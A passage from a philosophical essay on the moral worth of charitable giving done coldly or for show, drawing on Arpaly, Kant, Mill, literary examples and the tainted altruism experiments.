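Redirecting may be healthier. A woman who runs a grants programme may turn down two hundred applications a year, nearly all from people in real need, and she would soon resign if each refusal distressed her. Chappell replies to this sort of worry that he is asking which feelings fit the facts, not which are pleasant or useful. But he also accepts that people with limited minds can't regret everything regrettable, and that it is natural to find it harder to refuse someone you can see. So the grants officer may sleep soundly without being callous, though it would be more worrying if she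 came to think of the rejected applicants as just paperwork.

Mrs Jellyby, from Dickens's *Bleak House*, has been a favourite example for critics of giving abroad since the novel was published in 1853. She devotes herself to a settlement at Borrioboola-Gha, on the Niger, and her eyes seem to "see nothing nearer than Africa". While she dictates letters about coffee-growing, one of her small children falls down the stairs and another gets his head stuck in the railings.

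Mrs Jellyby is failing as a parent, not as a philanthropist, because her children have a special claim on her care and she doesn't meet it. Chappell points out that she would still be at fault if she felt terrible about neglecting them, which suggests that coldness isn't the main trouble. If she had no children and wrote the same letters from the same untidy room, she would be tiresome company, but she wouldn't be neglecting anyone.

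Dickens also makes the project fail, when the local king tries to sell the surviving settlers for rum. Mrs Jellyby therefore sacrifices her family's comfort for nothing, and we scorn her partly for her judgment. We can learn very little from her example about a father who feeds his children, helps them with their homework and sends £50 a month to a malaria charity.

### The shopkeeper and the man who wants his name in the paper

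The developer's case is different because what he does need not leave anyone worse off. Suppose he gives £400,000, enough to prevent about a hundred deaths. He has no interest in malaria. He wants people to think he is generous, and he would have given nothing if he had to do it anonymously.

Mill would have said that someone who does good coldly or for show does right, as he said of the man who rescues someone from drowning in the hope of pay. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant never denied that the shopkeeper does the right thing, only that the act has moral worth. Nomy Arpaly's *Moral Worth* (2002) points out that the familiar contrast, in which Kant cares about motives and utilitarians care only about results, is false.

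According to Arpaly, a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if she does it for the reasons that make it right. The shopkeeper earns no credit because he is honest for profit. The unreliability of the profit motive can't be the whole explanation, because even if some invisible hand made greedy shopkeepers behave perfectly, their honesty would still seem accidental. Arpaly compares him to a person who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal, and so picks a great novel but not because of anything that makes it great. The developer's gift is right because about a hundred people would otherwise die, but he gives for publicity, and he would sponsor a yacht race instead if his agent told him it would get more.

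He isn't wicked, though. Arpaly distinguishes a lack of good will from ill will, which responds to reasons that are by nature opposed to morality, such as the pleasure of hurting someone. Wanting a good name isn't such a reason, because, like love and money, it sometimes leads people to do good things and sometimes bad ones. The developer has shown no concern for anyone who might die of malaria, but he hasn't done anything blameworthy on this occasion.

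On this account, people who do good coldly deserve more credit than people who do it for show. Suppose a woman reads a charity's figures, feels nothing in particular, and sets up a monthly payment because people will die if she doesn't. She is responding to the reason that makes her gift right. Kant imagined a man with little natural sympathy who helps others purely from duty, and thought this man's help had moral worth. Chappell may be right that such people lack something, but it doesn't follow that they deserve no credit for what they do.

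Strong feelings don't guarantee that someone deserves credit either. Arpaly gives the example of Flaubert's Emma Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor and fills her kitchen with hungry tramps while recovering from the end of an affair. She is full of noble emotion, but she forgets her good works when the next lover appears. Arpaly suggests that she was in love with the romance of being good.

Arpaly uses the case of an extremist called Ron to argue that a sincere wish to do right isn't enough to earn credit. Ron would very much like to kill Tamara. He believes that killing is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong, and Tamara is Jewish, so he leaves her alone. He does the right thing because he wants to do right, but he thinks sparing her is right only because she belongs to his own people, which isn't what makes it wrong to kill her.

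Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is the reverse of Ron. He helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he must be a bad boy. If he was just squeamish, he did something good by luck. But Arpaly prefers to think that Huck has learned, over weeks on the raft, to see Jim as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. On that reading, he acts for the reason that matters and deserves praise. Philosophers who give credit only to people who act because an act is right must say that Huck deserves less. That seems hard to accept, since most readers would trust Huck more than Ron.

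### Worse than doing no good at all?

People often do more than deny credit to someone like the developer. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Daniel Pallotta's company organised fundraising events for AIDS and breast cancer research, raising more than $305 million over nine years. But it was a business, and when the public learned that Pallotta was earning nearly $400,000 a year, the outcry was so great that the company soon collapsed. By his account, donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

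In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) begin with Pallotta and ask whether people judge those who gain by doing good more harshly than those who only pursue their own gain. In their first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who hopes to win a woman's affection by volunteering for several hours a week where she works. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, others that she worked at a coffee shop. In both stories his motives were selfish and he did the job well. On a scale from 1 to 9, readers' ratings of his morality averaged 4.75 when he helped at the shelter and 5.62 when he helped at the coffee shop.

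This man closely resembles the one at the poolside who saves a child to impress the mother. His low score seems to imply that he should have pursued a woman who sold coffee instead, but a third group, who read both the shelter story and the coffee story, rated the men in them about equally moral, at 5.11 and 5.33. This group also saw that helping at the shelter did more good, which people who read only one story had not clearly recognised.

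In another experiment, Newman and Cain asked 93 people to imagine hiring someone to run a fundraising drive. Daniel P. took 5 per cent of what he raised, while a rival charged a flat $10,000 but might raise less. To avoid hiring Daniel, participants would give up on average about $59,000 of the money raised if it was for a company seeking investors, and about $173,000 if it was for a charity. If the charity could prevent a death for every $5,000, that $173,000 would prevent about 35 deaths.

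Newman and Cain think this happens because of what people compare the agent with. When a man does good for gain, we imagine him doing the same good without the gain, and he seems worse by comparison. When a man is simply selfish, we don't think to ask whether he could have been generous. They tested this by giving 145 people a story about Mulberry, a shop owner who wants more customers and spends several million dollars on either a donation or advertising. Some participants were also reminded that he could have spent the money the other way.

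In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) publicly registered their plans, then repeated this experiment with 501 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Both teams averaged people's ratings of how ethical and likeable Mulberry was and how much they approved of him.

| What participants read about Mulberry | Newman and Cain | Alcala and colleagues |
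|---|---|---|
| He donated for the publicity | 5.70 | 5.28 |
| He bought advertising | 6.34 | 6.76 |
| He donated, and could have bought advertising | 6.53 | 6.56 |
| He bought advertising, and could have donated | 5.49 | 5.58 |

The gap between the first two rows was borderline statistically significant in the original experiment but large in the replication, at 0.84 standard deviations. In both experiments, the reminder reversed the order. Alcala and colleagues also repeated the hiring experiment and got similar results. Under the original rules, they had to exclude 30 per cent of the participants, mostly for failing a comprehension check. When they included everyone, people still rated Daniel as less moral in the charity version.

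The effect seems real, but it is poor evidence that a selfish motive can make a donation worse than no donation. People who see both options, or merely hear that the other one existed, don't think it does. The questions were also mainly about Mulberry himself, and none asked whether the hospital should have returned the money.

Alcala and colleagues added a question about how deceptive Mulberry was. He scored 5.06 when he donated and 3.36 when he advertised. The reminder lowered the donor's score to 4.34 but didn't reverse the order. An advertisement is openly an attempt to sell something, whereas a donation for publicity invites people to believe that the donor cares. It is fair to object to that deception, and the objection resembles Scanlon's point about the friend who visits a hospital patient to get into her will. But Mulberry could avoid the deception by saying openly that the donation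 is good for business, and the children's hospital would be no worse off.

The advertiser in these experiments gave nothing to charity and spent millions on his shops. People who heard only that thought reasonably well of him, rating him 6.76 in the larger study. When they learned that the money could have gone to charity and also served his business, his score fell by more than a point. A woman who buys a coat benefits in the same way, because hardly anyone who admires it asks what else the money could have done. Singer's pond example reminds people of those other uses. It doesn't prove that she acted wrongly, but people's good opinion of her before the reminder is only weak evidence that she didn't.

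### Praise for people who should have done better

A house is burning so fiercely that nobody is obliged to go in. One woman goes in anyway and finds two children. She could easily carry out both, but she leaves one behind because she finds that child annoying. Leaving the second child is plainly wrong. The neighbours who stay outside do nothing wrong, yet the woman is braver than any of them, and a child is alive because of her.

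The philosopher Theron Pummer argued in 2016 that charitable giving can have the same structure. It may be wrong to give to a charity that does much less good than another, even if keeping the money would have been permissible. This view need not affect how much credit people deserve, although it can look like the mistake people make about Mulberry, since it seems to condemn the person who does some good and let off the person who does none. We can praise the woman for going into the fire and blame her for leaving the second child, without giving her whole conduct a single grade. Likewise, someone who gives a month's wages to a poorly run charity because she is moved by the people it serves may deserve far more credit than a neighbour who gives nothing, even if Pummer is right that she should have chosen a better charity.

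The developer may also choose badly. Suppose a local hospital offers to put his name above the door of a new wing that will save five lives, while the same money spent on nets would save a hundred. He chooses the wing out of vanity, but if the choice is wrong, it is wrong because ninety-five more people will die. If a retired nurse gave the same sum to the same wing out of love for the place where she had worked, just as many people would go without nets. She would deserve more credit than he does, but she would have as much reason to reconsider.

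The charities have a more practical reason to care about his motive, since it helps them predict what he will do. A man who gives for applause will probably prefer causes that look good in photographs, and may stop giving when the press coverage ends. The charities can still accept his money, without pretending among themselves that he is generous. Since he wants public recognition, they can thank him publicly and offer to print his name on the nets.
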